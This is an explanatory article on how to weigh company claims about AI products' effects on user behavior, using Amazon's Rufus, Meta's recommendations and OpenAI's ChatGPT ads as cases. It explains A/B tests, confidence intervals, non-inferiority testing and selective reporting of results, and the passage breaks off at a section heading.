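# How much weight to give company claims about AI's influence on user behavior

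## The claims, the experiments behind them, and why they are hard to judge

Companies often make public claims about how their AI products, such as chatbots, shopping assistants and the systems that choose which posts and videos each person sees on a social network, affect what people do. An effect claim is a claim that a product changes behavior, for example that people who have it buy more or stay in an app longer. A null claim is a claim that it does not, for example that adding ads to a chatbot does not reduce people's trust in it. The evidence for either is usually an internal test, an experiment that the company ran and analysed on its own product, with data outsiders cannot see.

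Some of the claims are about purchases, and others are about time spent in an app. According to Fortune (2025), Amazon told investors in October 2025 that shoppers who use Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who don't, and that it expected Rufus to bring in over $10 billion a year in extra sales. By February the sales figure had grown to nearly $12 billion, according to Modern Retail (2026). In its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta credited its AI recommendations with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-posting app.

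Companies tend to claim that a feature has had no effect when it is new and people might resent it. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in a March 2026 update to *Reklaamide testimine ChatGPT‑s*, the Estonian edition of its page on testing ads in ChatGPT. Google has offered similar reassurance about the quality of the clicks its search engine sends to websites. Companies also claim that their safeguards work. An Instagram executive told a jury in August 2026 that many features of its teen accounts cut the time teenagers spend in the app, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service.

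### Who the claims are for

Advertisers pay platforms to change what people buy, so a platform that sells ads gains from saying that its influence is strong. Investors reward growth in use and revenue, which gives the company another reason to say so. Users, regulators and juries may see strong influence as manipulation or addiction, so the company usually gains from telling them that its influence is weak. Safeguards are the exception, because a company defending its treatment of teenagers wants the jury to believe that its protective features change behavior a lot.

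Meta's statements in the summer of 2026 are a well-documented case. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on July 29, finance chief Susan Li told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, "largely driven by" better recommendations. Two days earlier, a trial had opened in Tennessee, where the state accused Meta of designing Instagram to be deceptively addictive for young people. On August 20 Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told the jury, "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent." According to MLex, she added that ads lose value the longer a person stays, and that it is a misconception that more time means more ad money. Li had told investors that Meta's revenue depends on how engaging its apps are and how well it earns from that engagement.

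Li's remarks to investors and Lyons's to the jury do not strictly contradict each other, though they give quite different pictures of the same app. Li was describing what had happened to time spent, and Lyons was describing what the engineers tune the system for. Software that brings people back more often can increase their total time as a by-product. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist gave the jury roughly this account four days later, saying that the goal is more "sessions" by teenagers, not more raw time, though time has been rising. Li's remarks partly support this, since Li measured Instagram's biggest ranking improvement by a rise in sessions. But Li also named time spent as a sign that the improvement was working. Lyons's point about ads also proves less than Lyons needed it to, because additional minutes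 can still earn something even if they earn less than earlier ones.

In February, at an earlier trial over social media addiction, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testified that Instagram had moved away from time targets. Fortune (2026) reported that the opposing lawyer had just produced internal documents with a goal of 40 minutes a day in 2023 and 46 in 2026. In late August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026).

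An older pair of statements is harder to reconcile. Zuckerberg dismissed the idea that Facebook had influenced the 2016 US election as "crazy". At the time, Facebook's website had a section of "success stories" about political campaigns that had used the platform to sway voters, which the company later took down, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Quietly Hid Webpages Bragging of Ability to Influence Elections* (2018). One story was about Pat Toomey's Senate campaign. According to Quartz, Facebook said the campaign's made-for-Facebook content had raised voter intent, a polling measure of whom people are likely to support, by double digits in key groups.

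Companies sometimes address advertisers and users in the same announcement. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) offered advertisers new ways to measure the effects of ChatGPT ads. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), WorkMagic, one of OpenAI's measurement partners, had found a statistically significant rise in purchases for a wellness brand called Dose, and OpenAI also assured readers that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. These statements can both be true, since an ad can sell a product without altering the text beside it. But OpenAI had a reason to want a result like Dose's. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn in August that ChatGPT ads weren't performing, days before OpenAI announced that the business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion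 a year.

### How an A/B test works

Most technology companies settle questions about their products with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions and compare how those users behave. The method is so central to the business that OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that sells A/B-testing software, in September 2025.

In an invented example, a company has built an AI assistant for its shopping app and wants to know whether the assistant increases purchases. The company picks 2,000 users and gives the assistant to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 1,000, the control group, get the app as it was. After a week, 100 people in the control group (10%) and 130 people with the assistant (13%) have bought something.

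Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a feature differ from people who don't. Someone who opens a shopping assistant may already have decided to buy. Amazon's 60% figure compares Rufus users with non-users, so part of the gap, possibly most of it, could come from differences between the shoppers themselves. Random assignment spreads shoppers who are keen to buy about evenly across both groups, leaving the assistant as the only systematic difference between them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a sponsored prompt in Rufus continue the conversation about that brand, Modern Retail reported. Without a control group of similar shoppers who never saw the prompt, nobody can tell how many would have asked about the brand anyway.

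The effect size in the invented test is 3 percentage points. A marketing department would probably call it a 30% increase, since 13 is 30% more than 10, and both descriptions are correct. But a different run of coin tosses would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from chance in sampling. For a difference between two percentages it is

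√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate gives the 95% confidence interval, here from 0.2 to 5.8 points. If the company ran the test over and over and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. So the "30% increase" is compatible with a true increase of 2%, and also with one of 58%.

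The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the assistant did nothing. Here it is about 0.035. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one passes. The chance that the assistant is useless also depends on how often features of this kind work at all, which the p-value does not measure. It is a mistake, though a common one, to read 0.035 as that chance.

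Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Suppose the assistant raises the purchase rate from 10% to 11%. With 1,000 people in each group, the company would get a significant result only about 11% of the time. To raise the power to 80%, the usual target, it would need nearly 15,000 people in each group.

Low power is a particular problem for null claims. A company that ran the small test and reported "no significant effect" would be telling the truth, but it would probably get that result whether or not the assistant had a modest effect. Even if exactly 10% of each group had bought something, the confidence interval would run from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.6, so the test couldn't rule out a loss of a quarter of all purchases. Readers therefore need the interval to judge a null claim, and companies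 seldom publish it.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many users make an estimate ten times as precise, and large platforms can detect tiny effects. The ranking improvement that Li described to investors raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. It was the largest improvement from a single release on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. If the standard deviation of sessions per user equaled the average, an assumption invented here for illustration, detecting a 0.15% rise with 80% power would take about 7 million people in each group. Instagram has 2 billion users a day, so Meta could easily run such a test, but it gave investors no sample size or standard error with the figure.

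### What peer review and preregistration check

In peer review, a journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few specialists, who judge whether the design suits the question, whether the analysis is sound and whether the conclusions go further than the results. The reviewers can demand changes or advise the editor to reject the paper. But they work mostly from the manuscript. They rarely redo the analysis from the raw data, and they can't know about an experiment that the researchers left out.

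Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's design and analysis, made before the results are known. It guards against selective reporting, where a researcher measures twenty outcomes and presents the one that changed as if it had been the study's focus all along. Anyone can compare the public plan with the finished paper to see whether the main outcome, the sample size or the analysis changed. This safeguard works only if someone makes the comparison, and it doesn't ensure that the plan is good, since a company could preregister clicks as its measure of trust.

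Neither practice establishes that the data are genuine or reveals experiments that nobody registered or submitted. Companies usually don't register or submit their internal tests, and a figure in an earnings call has normally been through neither process. The company's analysts may well have written down a plan in their own software before the test began, which is good discipline, but outsiders can't compare that plan with the reported results.

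### Large samples and sole control of the record

Outside researchers would value the companies' data, partly because their own studies are small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies, nearly all of them randomized, of how access to AI changes what people can do. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If we assume the same invented spread as before, a study of 110 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 53% or larger. A platform could detect an effect hundreds of times smaller, and could do so among people using its product for their own purposes rather than volunteers doing a set task.

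Paskov and colleagues sort the ways such a study can go wrong into three categories, and company tests do better on some than on others. Internal validity is whether the study supports a conclusion about cause in the setting where it took place, and a well-run A/B test is strong here. External validity is whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Testing on real users helps a great deal with this, provided they are the users the claim is about. Construct validity is whether the study measures what the claim is about. A large sample doesn't improve construct validity, so a company with a billion users can measure return visits almost perfectly and still know little about trust.

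The company holds everything an outsider would need to check all of this. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), proposes asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The guide is mainly about claims of ability, such as "graduate-level reasoning", but its method is also meant to apply to claims about effects on society. Outsiders can often find out what was tested for an ability claim, because the test is a published benchmark, but when the test is internal, only the company can tell them. The company also decides which experiments to run, which metrics to record, which results to mention and whether to release the rest, and it has a financial stake in the outcome.

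The numbers may still be accurate. A company that fooled itself about which features work would make worse products, so it has good reason to run honest tests for its own use. The trouble arises when it turns its internal results into public claims. Lawsuits sometimes let outsiders see the internal record. Internal Meta documents were central to the Tennessee case, according to *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (Hall, 2026). MLex reported that Meta's lawyer argued in that case that staying silent about internal research is not deceptive unless the law imposes a duty to disclose it. The judge refused to end the case on that ground, and the parties later settled.

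Academic researchers have interests too. They need publications, some take company money, and striking results help their careers. But other researchers can usually run a similar study and report if they don't find the same result, whereas nobody outside Meta can rerun an experiment on Instagram's ranking system.

### Randomization, independence, open data and peer review

The words "rigorous" and "scientific" cover at least four qualities of evidence, which people often treat as one. A study can have any of them without the others. Randomization lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the product. Independence means that the people who ran and analysed the study do not gain from a particular answer, and that nobody who does gain can stop them from publishing. Open data let others redo the calculations and try different ones. Peer review means that specialists have looked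 for mistakes before publication.

An ordinary internal A/B test is randomized, but it isn't independent, open or peer reviewed. If the company's scientists write it up for a journal, it gains peer review, but the data may stay closed and the company still chose which experiment to write up. A university survey that compares heavy and light users of a chatbot may be independent, open and peer reviewed, but still not show whether the chatbot caused the differences between them. A separate firm measured the Dose result, which is better than OpenAI measuring it alone, but that firm is OpenAI's partner in measuring ads, and OpenAI picked the result for its announcement.

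Some of the four are also easier for a reader to make up for when they are missing. A competent statistician with a full report can do much of what a journal's reviewers would have done. Missing randomization is much harder to make up for. Even if Amazon published every row of its Rufus data and had a journal review the analysis, the 60% figure would still compare people who chose to open the assistant with people who did not.

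## Working out what a company tested from what it says

Every claim about influence is a comparison, even when the company mentions only one side of it. To say that ads have not affected trust is to compare people who see ads with people who don't, or the same people before and after the ads arrived. The first step in judging a claim is therefore to write it out as a full comparison: who the people were, whom the company compared them with, on what outcome, and over what period. Public claims often leave several of these blank. A company that wanted outsiders to understand its result would state:

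- who the users were, including their country, age and subscription plan
- whom the company compared them with, and what decided which group a person ended up in
- how many people each group contained
- what exactly the company counted or asked
- when the test started and how long it ran
- the result in each group, as well as the difference between them
- the confidence interval around the difference
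- how many people in the group with the feature actually saw or used it

A company can disclose all of this in a short paragraph without revealing anything private about any user. The second item matters most because it determines whether the number can be evidence about causation.

For the fourth item, Stanford HAI's distinction between criteria and constructs is useful. People can measure a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, directly, but they can measure an abstract construct, such as intelligence, only through signs of it. Purchases are a criterion and trust is a construct, so a company that makes a claim about trust also has to argue that whatever it counted stands for trust.

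### Designs that could lie behind the same sentence

Suppose a company announces that its shopping assistant "increased purchases by 10%". In the best case, the company ran an A/B test, giving the assistant to a random half of its shoppers. The difference in purchases between the two halves is then an estimate of the assistant's effect on those shoppers during the test.

Even in a randomized experiment, the company can't force anyone to open an assistant, so it has to compare everyone who had the assistant available, including the people who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. The measured effect is usually small. If 10% of shoppers open the assistant and it raises their chance of buying by 2 percentage points, the purchase rate for the whole group rises by only 0.2 points. An analyst can divide the 0.2 points by 10% to recover the 2-point effect on the people who opened it, provided that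 having the assistant available didn't affect the others. But if the analyst drops the people who ignored the assistant and compares the rest with the control group, the comparison loses the benefit of randomization.

Companies can also randomize places instead of people, running an ad in some regions and withholding it in others. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI is exploring geography-based experiments with three measurement firms so that advertisers can estimate how many extra sales their ads bring. These experiments work like A/B tests, but a country has far fewer regions than people, so the estimates are noisier, and a storm or a local sale can distort them.

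A before-and-after comparison is weaker, because other things change at the same time. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, observed that Amazon shoppers who were casually comparing gifts in December came back in January with specific needs and bought things. A company that launched an assistant at New Year and compared the two months would wrongly credit the assistant with this seasonal change in shopping.

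One remedy is to track a second group that didn't get the product. In a hypothetical case, the share of Americans who trust a chatbot falls from 70% to 69% after ads arrive, while in Canada, which has no ads yet, it rises from 70% to 71%. Based on the American figures alone, the ads seem to have lowered trust by 1 percentage point. Compared with Canada, the loss is 2 points, assuming that trust in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

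The company may instead have compared people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't, without random assignment to even out the differences between them. Analysts can try to correct for those differences by matching each user with a non-user who has a similar purchase history. Matching helps with lasting differences between shoppers, but a purchase history doesn't show what someone came to the shop for that day.

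Some figures don't compare people who have the product with people who don't. In October, OpenAI announced the rise in purchases for the wellness brand Dose, and also that 93% of the visitors ChatGPT ads sent to Portland Leather were new. Readers can't interpret that second figure without knowing what share of the brand's other visitors were new. Another figure was that WeightWatchers' "attributed" cost of winning a customer was 15.3% lower through ChatGPT ads than through its paid search ads on average. In advertising, attribution means crediting a purchase to an ad the buyer saw or clicked, whether or not they would have bought anyway. Of the three results, only the one for Dose is meant to measure what the ads caused.

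A company's wording partly indicates what it tested. "Increased" and "incremental" imply a cause, while "users are more likely to" only describes a pattern. But a causal word doesn't guarantee that the study was designed to test causation. OpenAI's best-known statement about its ads uses a causal word without stating a study design.

### OpenAI's statement about ads and trust

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to logged-in US adults on its Free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. In the March 26 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", "low dismissal rates of ads" and ads that were becoming more relevant. It said these "positive signals support moving into the next phase of our pilot". That phase began with Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

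The claim about trust is roughly that, at some point in the first 45 days, US adults on two ChatGPT plans, some of whom had seen ads, scored the same as a comparison group or the same as before. OpenAI did not name any comparison group or the measures it used, and it gave no sample size or confidence interval.

OpenAI was at least candid about how early the results were, introducing them with "We're seeing". The pilot was about six weeks old, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Six weeks is long enough to detect a sharp reaction but not a slow loss of confidence. Many users had seen ads for less time than that. In February, an OpenAI spokesperson said that only a subset of eligible users were in the test and that the rest would join over several weeks, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

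Because OpenAI introduced ads in stages, it could have had a proper control group for its claim of "no impact". If it picked the first users at random, it could compare their trust with that of similar users who weren't yet getting ads. But it mentioned no such group in the update. By March OpenAI was preparing to show ads to all Free and Go users in the US, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users*. After that, it would have a similar group without ads only if it deliberately kept some users ad-free.

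A few months later, David Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ads business, said in Digiday's *‘There’s two ways to build these platforms’* that the company was "very watchful on user metrics" to make sure they "stay strong" as ads enter each new market. That sounds more like a before-and-after comparison than an A/B test, though OpenAI may well do both.

The average also depends on whose trust OpenAI measured. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson said that about 85% of ChatGPT users were eligible for ads at the time of the update, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. If, hypothetically, ads lowered trust by 5 points among people who had seen one, and a fifth of the people surveyed had, the average would fall by only 1 point, which a small survey would miss. The share who had seen at least one ad over six weeks must have been higher than the daily figure, but OpenAI didn't include it in the update.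 Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa have since examined who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

One agency executive said ads in the ChatGPT pilot appeared too rarely for anyone to fully understand their impact, eMarketer reported. If so, the pilot was also a weak test of how a normal amount of advertising would affect trust. The users who most disliked the ads could also avoid them by paying for a plan without ads, or by staying on the Free plan and giving up some of their daily messages. If OpenAI measured trust only among people who still had ads, it left out those who disliked the ads enough to opt out.

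The trust metrics might be anything from survey answers to return visits. "Low dismissal rates" is easier to interpret, since dismissing an ad is a definite action, but "low" doesn't specify the rate. In June OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, said that the rate at which users close ads had fallen by 50% since February, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions*. That could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

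Even if OpenAI measured everything well, its trust results support a narrow claim better than a broad one. Stanford HAI describes a similar problem with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialized science in general needs more evidence, and the score does little to support a claim about general reasoning. OpenAI's results may well show that the company's chosen measures held steady in the US for a few weeks. To conclude that ads did not reduce trust, a reader would also need a comparison group and some reason to think the measures capture trust. A six-week pilot is far from enough to show that ads won't reduce trust in other countries or when users see more ads.

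Stanford HAI's checklist covers whether a test includes all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended concept, carries over to other settings and takes account of how people will use the result. It leaves out internal validity, probably because a benchmark score isn't a claim about cause. Internal validity is the first check to add for claims about influence on users, since those claims are causal.

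In fairness to OpenAI, in March it was only justifying a larger pilot. That required less evidence than a general assurance about trust would, because a company can reverse a pilot and new countries bring new data. By August 31, ads were running in more than 40 countries and the assurance had become vaguer. OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", and that this gave it confidence to expand further. Unlike "no impact", "strong" describes a level and not a change, so it could arguably cover a trust score that fell from 80 to 76.

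Press summaries can also change a claim. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* turned the March statement into a claim that ads "have not measurably impacted" trust metrics. That is easier to defend than what OpenAI said, so it helps to check the original wording before judging OpenAI's claim.

### What it takes to show "no impact"

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. It can show that the effect is probably smaller than some amount, and the confidence interval tells the reader what that amount is. Suppose that 70% of users say they trust a product (all the numbers in this example are invented). The company surveys 2,000 people who see ads and 2,000 who don't, and finds 70% in both groups. The 95% interval extends on either side of zero by

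1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with ads having cost the product the trust of 28 users in every 1,000. With 200,000 people in each group, the interval shrinks to about 0.3 points either way, and the company can rule out a loss of more than about 3 users in 1,000. It could announce "no impact" after either survey.

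An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect, so a small test can easily give a null result. An equivalence test requires the company to show that any change is small. Before the test, the company fixes a margin, the largest change it is willing to tolerate. The test starts from the assumption that the true change is at least that large, and the company can report equivalence only if the data contradict this. In practice, the whole confidence interval has to fall inside the margin. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version, which rules out only a change for the worse beyond the margin. It suits a test of whether ads reduce trust, since few people would object if ads made users trust ChatGPT more.

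The table applies a margin of 1 percentage point to four invented results, all starting from 70% trust without ads.

| People in each group | Change in trust with ads | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Rules out a loss of 1 point or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −2.0 | −4.9 to +0.9 | No | No |
| 200,000 | 0 | −0.3 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

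In the second row, the company's best estimate is that ads reduced trust by 2 points, yet it could truthfully report no statistically significant impact. In the last row, trust did fall, so "no impact" would be false, but the company has good evidence that the loss is under 1 point. If ads do no harm, a company needs about 33,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 1 point, which is a large sample for a university study but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

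The method is standard in medicine. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) explains that researchers accept a new treatment that works slightly less well because they expect some other benefit, such as fewer side effects. They set the largest acceptable loss of effect, called the margin, in advance, using past data and physicians' experience. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) likewise treats the choice of margin as partly statistical and partly a matter of clinical judgment.

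It is harder to let a company that sells ads decide how much loss of trust is acceptable. A patient who accepts a slightly weaker drug usually gets milder side effects in return. When ads reduce trust, users bear the loss and the company collects the revenue, although OpenAI argues that users also gain because ads pay for free access. The company therefore has a reason to choose a generous margin for acceptable loss, so it should publish that margin with the result. It should also say whether the margin is in percentage points or percent. If 70% of users trust a product, a loss of 1 percentage point is larger than a loss of 1%, which is only 0.7 points.

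Some technology companies already test for harm in this way. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. A team that wants people to play more music might name podcast listening as a guardrail metric, meaning one that must not fall by more than a set margin. The change has to pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail. Spotify also runs deterioration tests, which raise an alarm if there is significant evidence that a metric has got worse and are much easier to pass. The rules don't specify how large a decline a deterioration test must be able to detect, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that the data were noisy.

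"No impact on consumer trust metrics" could mean that OpenAI showed any loss of trust was smaller than a margin it had fixed beforehand, or only that it didn't detect a loss. The first result is harder to get with more than one metric. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when every guardrail metric has to pass, the company needn't make each test stricter, but it does need more statistical power. With three unrelated metrics and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless change would pass all three only about half the time. A company that had shown this result for every metric could publish a far better claim than "no impact".

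### Amazon's shopping assistant

Amazon's claims about Rufus have the opposite problem, since nobody doubts that the gap between the groups is large. On one page, Amazon described customers who use Rufus as "over 60% more likely to make a purchase during that shopping trip". On another, it called them "60%+ more likely to convert", meaning to buy. Neither sentence identifies the comparison group, which Fortune described as shoppers who don't use the assistant.

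The phrase "during that shopping trip" suggests that Amazon may have compared trips rather than people. If it compared trips by the same customers with and without Rufus, the result couldn't be explained by some people shopping more than others, but customers might still have used Rufus more on days when they were already keener to buy.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Amazon's customers make 10,000 shopping trips. Shoppers who have come to buy have a 30% chance of buying and browsers have a 5% chance, whether or not they use the assistant. People open it on 1,000 trips, 440 by shoppers who have come to buy and 560 by browsers. Those trips produce 132 + 28 = 160 purchases, a rate of 16%. The other 9,000 trips, 1,800 by shoppers who have come to buy and 7,200 by browsers, produce 540 + 360 = 900 purchases, a rate of 10%. Shoppers who use the assistant are therefore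 60% more likely to buy, although it has no effect on anyone. The gap arises because shoppers who have come to buy open the assistant on about 20% of their trips, and browsers on about 7%.

Some of Rufus's features make this sort of gap almost inevitable. According to Modern Retail, in 2025 Amazon introduced "Auto Buy", which lets customers tell Rufus to buy a product once it reaches a price they choose. Someone who sets that up has already decided to buy. If Amazon counts these purchases, part of the 60% comes from customers who used Rufus to complete a purchase they had already decided on.

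Outside data show the same pattern. Sensor Tower found that shoppers who interact with Rufus are 2.74 times as likely to buy, a wider gap than Amazon reported, and called this "a clear indicator of high-intent behavior". It also argued that Rufus helps people decide faster. That may be true, but comparing shoppers who use Rufus with those who don't can't establish it. The finding that shoppers who use Rufus more also buy more doesn't show that Rufus caused the purchases either, because someone close to buying has more questions to ask.

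Amazon has since changed both the product and the claim. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping (Axios, 2026, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*). In October, chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that US customers who use the new assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). This figure measures the size of an order rather than whether the shopper buys, so it doesn't update the 60% figure. People planning a large or complicated purchase have more reason to ask for help, so the gap could again come from which shoppers choose to use the assistant. Larger orders also don't guarantee more sales, since a customer who replaces two $30 orders with one $45 order spends 50% more per order but 25% less in total.

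Amazon estimates that Rufus brought in nearly $12 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not have happened without the assistant. The estimate therefore depends on what the same shoppers would have bought on their own, which Amazon could measure with an A/B test comparing total spending by shoppers with and without Rufus. If the $12 billion came from a test like that, it is much better evidence of influence than either percentage, and publishing the comparison would strengthen Amazon's case.

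## Correcting for the choice of which experiments to report

Even if Amazon's $12 billion estimate came from a well-run A/B test, a reader would need to know how many other tests Amazon ran and why it published this result. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. The public hears about very few of the tests that large companies run, and a company can choose which ones to publish after it has seen the results. This selective reporting can mislead people even when every published number is accurate.

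### How companies select results

The simplest way for a company to select results is to publish only the tests that went well. It can also select within a single test. It may try several versions of a feature and report the one that did best, record dozens of metrics and report the one that improved, or split users by age or country and report the group that responded. Optimizely, which sells A/B-testing software, describes a test whose apparent success was a fluke in its blog post *Product Experimentation Pitfalls, Post #3* (2018). The test compared four versions of a product on 25 metrics, so about five of the 100 comparisons should have looked statistically significant even if no version had any effect.

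A company can also choose when to stop an experiment. Suppose an analyst checks a test ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If the feature does nothing, the chance of a significant result rises from 5% to about 19%. Some testing software reports "always-valid" p-values, which correct for repeated checking.

A company can also avoid an unwelcome result by never running the study. Statistical methods that partly correct for hidden results can't correct for this. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) recounts allegations that four Meta employees took to Congress. The employees said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality devices, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta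 replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

Selection can happen without bad faith. If a press office asks every product team for its best result, the numbers it collects will be misleading as a set, even if every team tells the truth.

### How often useless features look like successes

At the usual 5% level, a test of a feature that does nothing gives a significant result 5% of the time, and half of those results are favorable. The chance of avoiding a favorable false alarm is therefore 0.975 for one test and 0.975^k for k independent tests. The chance of at least one is

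1 − 0.975^k.

| Tests of useless features | Chance of at least one significant favorable result | Average size of the best result, in standard errors | p-value the best result should beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 12% | 1.16 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 40% | 1.87 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 92% | 2.51 | 0.0005 |

In the invented shopping test from earlier, each group had 1,000 people and 10% of the control group bought something. If a company ran 20 tests of that size on useless features, the best result would show a gain of about 2.5 percentage points on average. The company could then announce that this feature raised purchases by 25%.

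The last column of the table applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The invented test had a p-value of 0.035. That is fair evidence if it was the company's only test, but weak evidence if it was the best of 20, because the best of 20 useless features would look at least that good about 30% of the time.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but metrics within one experiment are usually correlated. People who click more also tend to buy more, for example, so 25 metrics may give far fewer than 25 separate chances of a fluke, in which case the Bonferroni correction is too strict. Correlated metrics are a much smaller problem for a reader than not knowing how many comparisons the company made.

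Researchers can also apply the correction unevenly. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta published research on benefits to well-being that counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. Studies of Facebook's possible harms around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, corrected for multiple comparisons. One of them estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers did not count it as significant. The correction was reasonable, but if researchers use a looser standard for benefits than for harms, the published record will lean toward benefits even when each paper follows its own rules.

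### False positive risk

Suppose that a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and that its tests have 80% power. It will get significant gains from about 80 of the ideas that work. The other 900 do nothing, but 2.5% of them, or about 22.5, will show significant gains anyway. The company sees 102.5 wins, and 22.5 of them, or 22%, are false. This is the false positive risk, the probability that a significant result reflects no real effect. If s is the share of ideas that work, the risk for a favorable result is

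0.025 × (1 − s) / [0.025 × (1 − s) + power × s].

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives this from Bayes' rule and applies it to success rates that companies and their employees have made public.

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
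| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The success rates are rough because companies count successes differently and can observe only the share of tests that produce a win, not the share of ideas that truly worked. In the example above, 10.25% of the tests were wins and the true success rate was 10%, yet more than a fifth of the wins were false. Kohavi and Chen have proposed ways to estimate the true rate from the observed one, using examples from Expedia and Optimizely.

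The table also assumes one comparison per idea. Suppose instead that the company checks five independent metrics for each of the 1,000 ideas and announces a win if any metric shows an improvement. Suppose also that each idea that works really improves only one metric. About 107 of the 900 useless ideas would then produce a win, compared with 82 of the 100 that work, so more than half of the announced wins would be false.

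A reader who knows the exact p-value can improve on the averages in the table, because results just under 0.05 are false more often than average and results far below 0.05 are false less often. Airbnb's search team treats only p-values below 0.01 as significant and repeats any test whose p-value falls between 0.01 and 0.10, according to a note Kohavi added to the authors' copy of the paper.

Very large effects also deserve suspicion. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer examine a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The test had only 157 visitors, of whom 15 took the action. With so few visitors, it had about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, already a large one. Even if 33% of tested changes worked, as at Microsoft, a statistically significant result from such a test would have a 63% chance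 of being a false positive. The three had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain near that size.

False positive risk matters less for the biggest platforms' headline figures, because a company that tests tens of millions of people can be almost certain that an effect isn't zero. A reader has more reason to ask whether the published figure is too high than whether the effect is real.

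### The winner's curse

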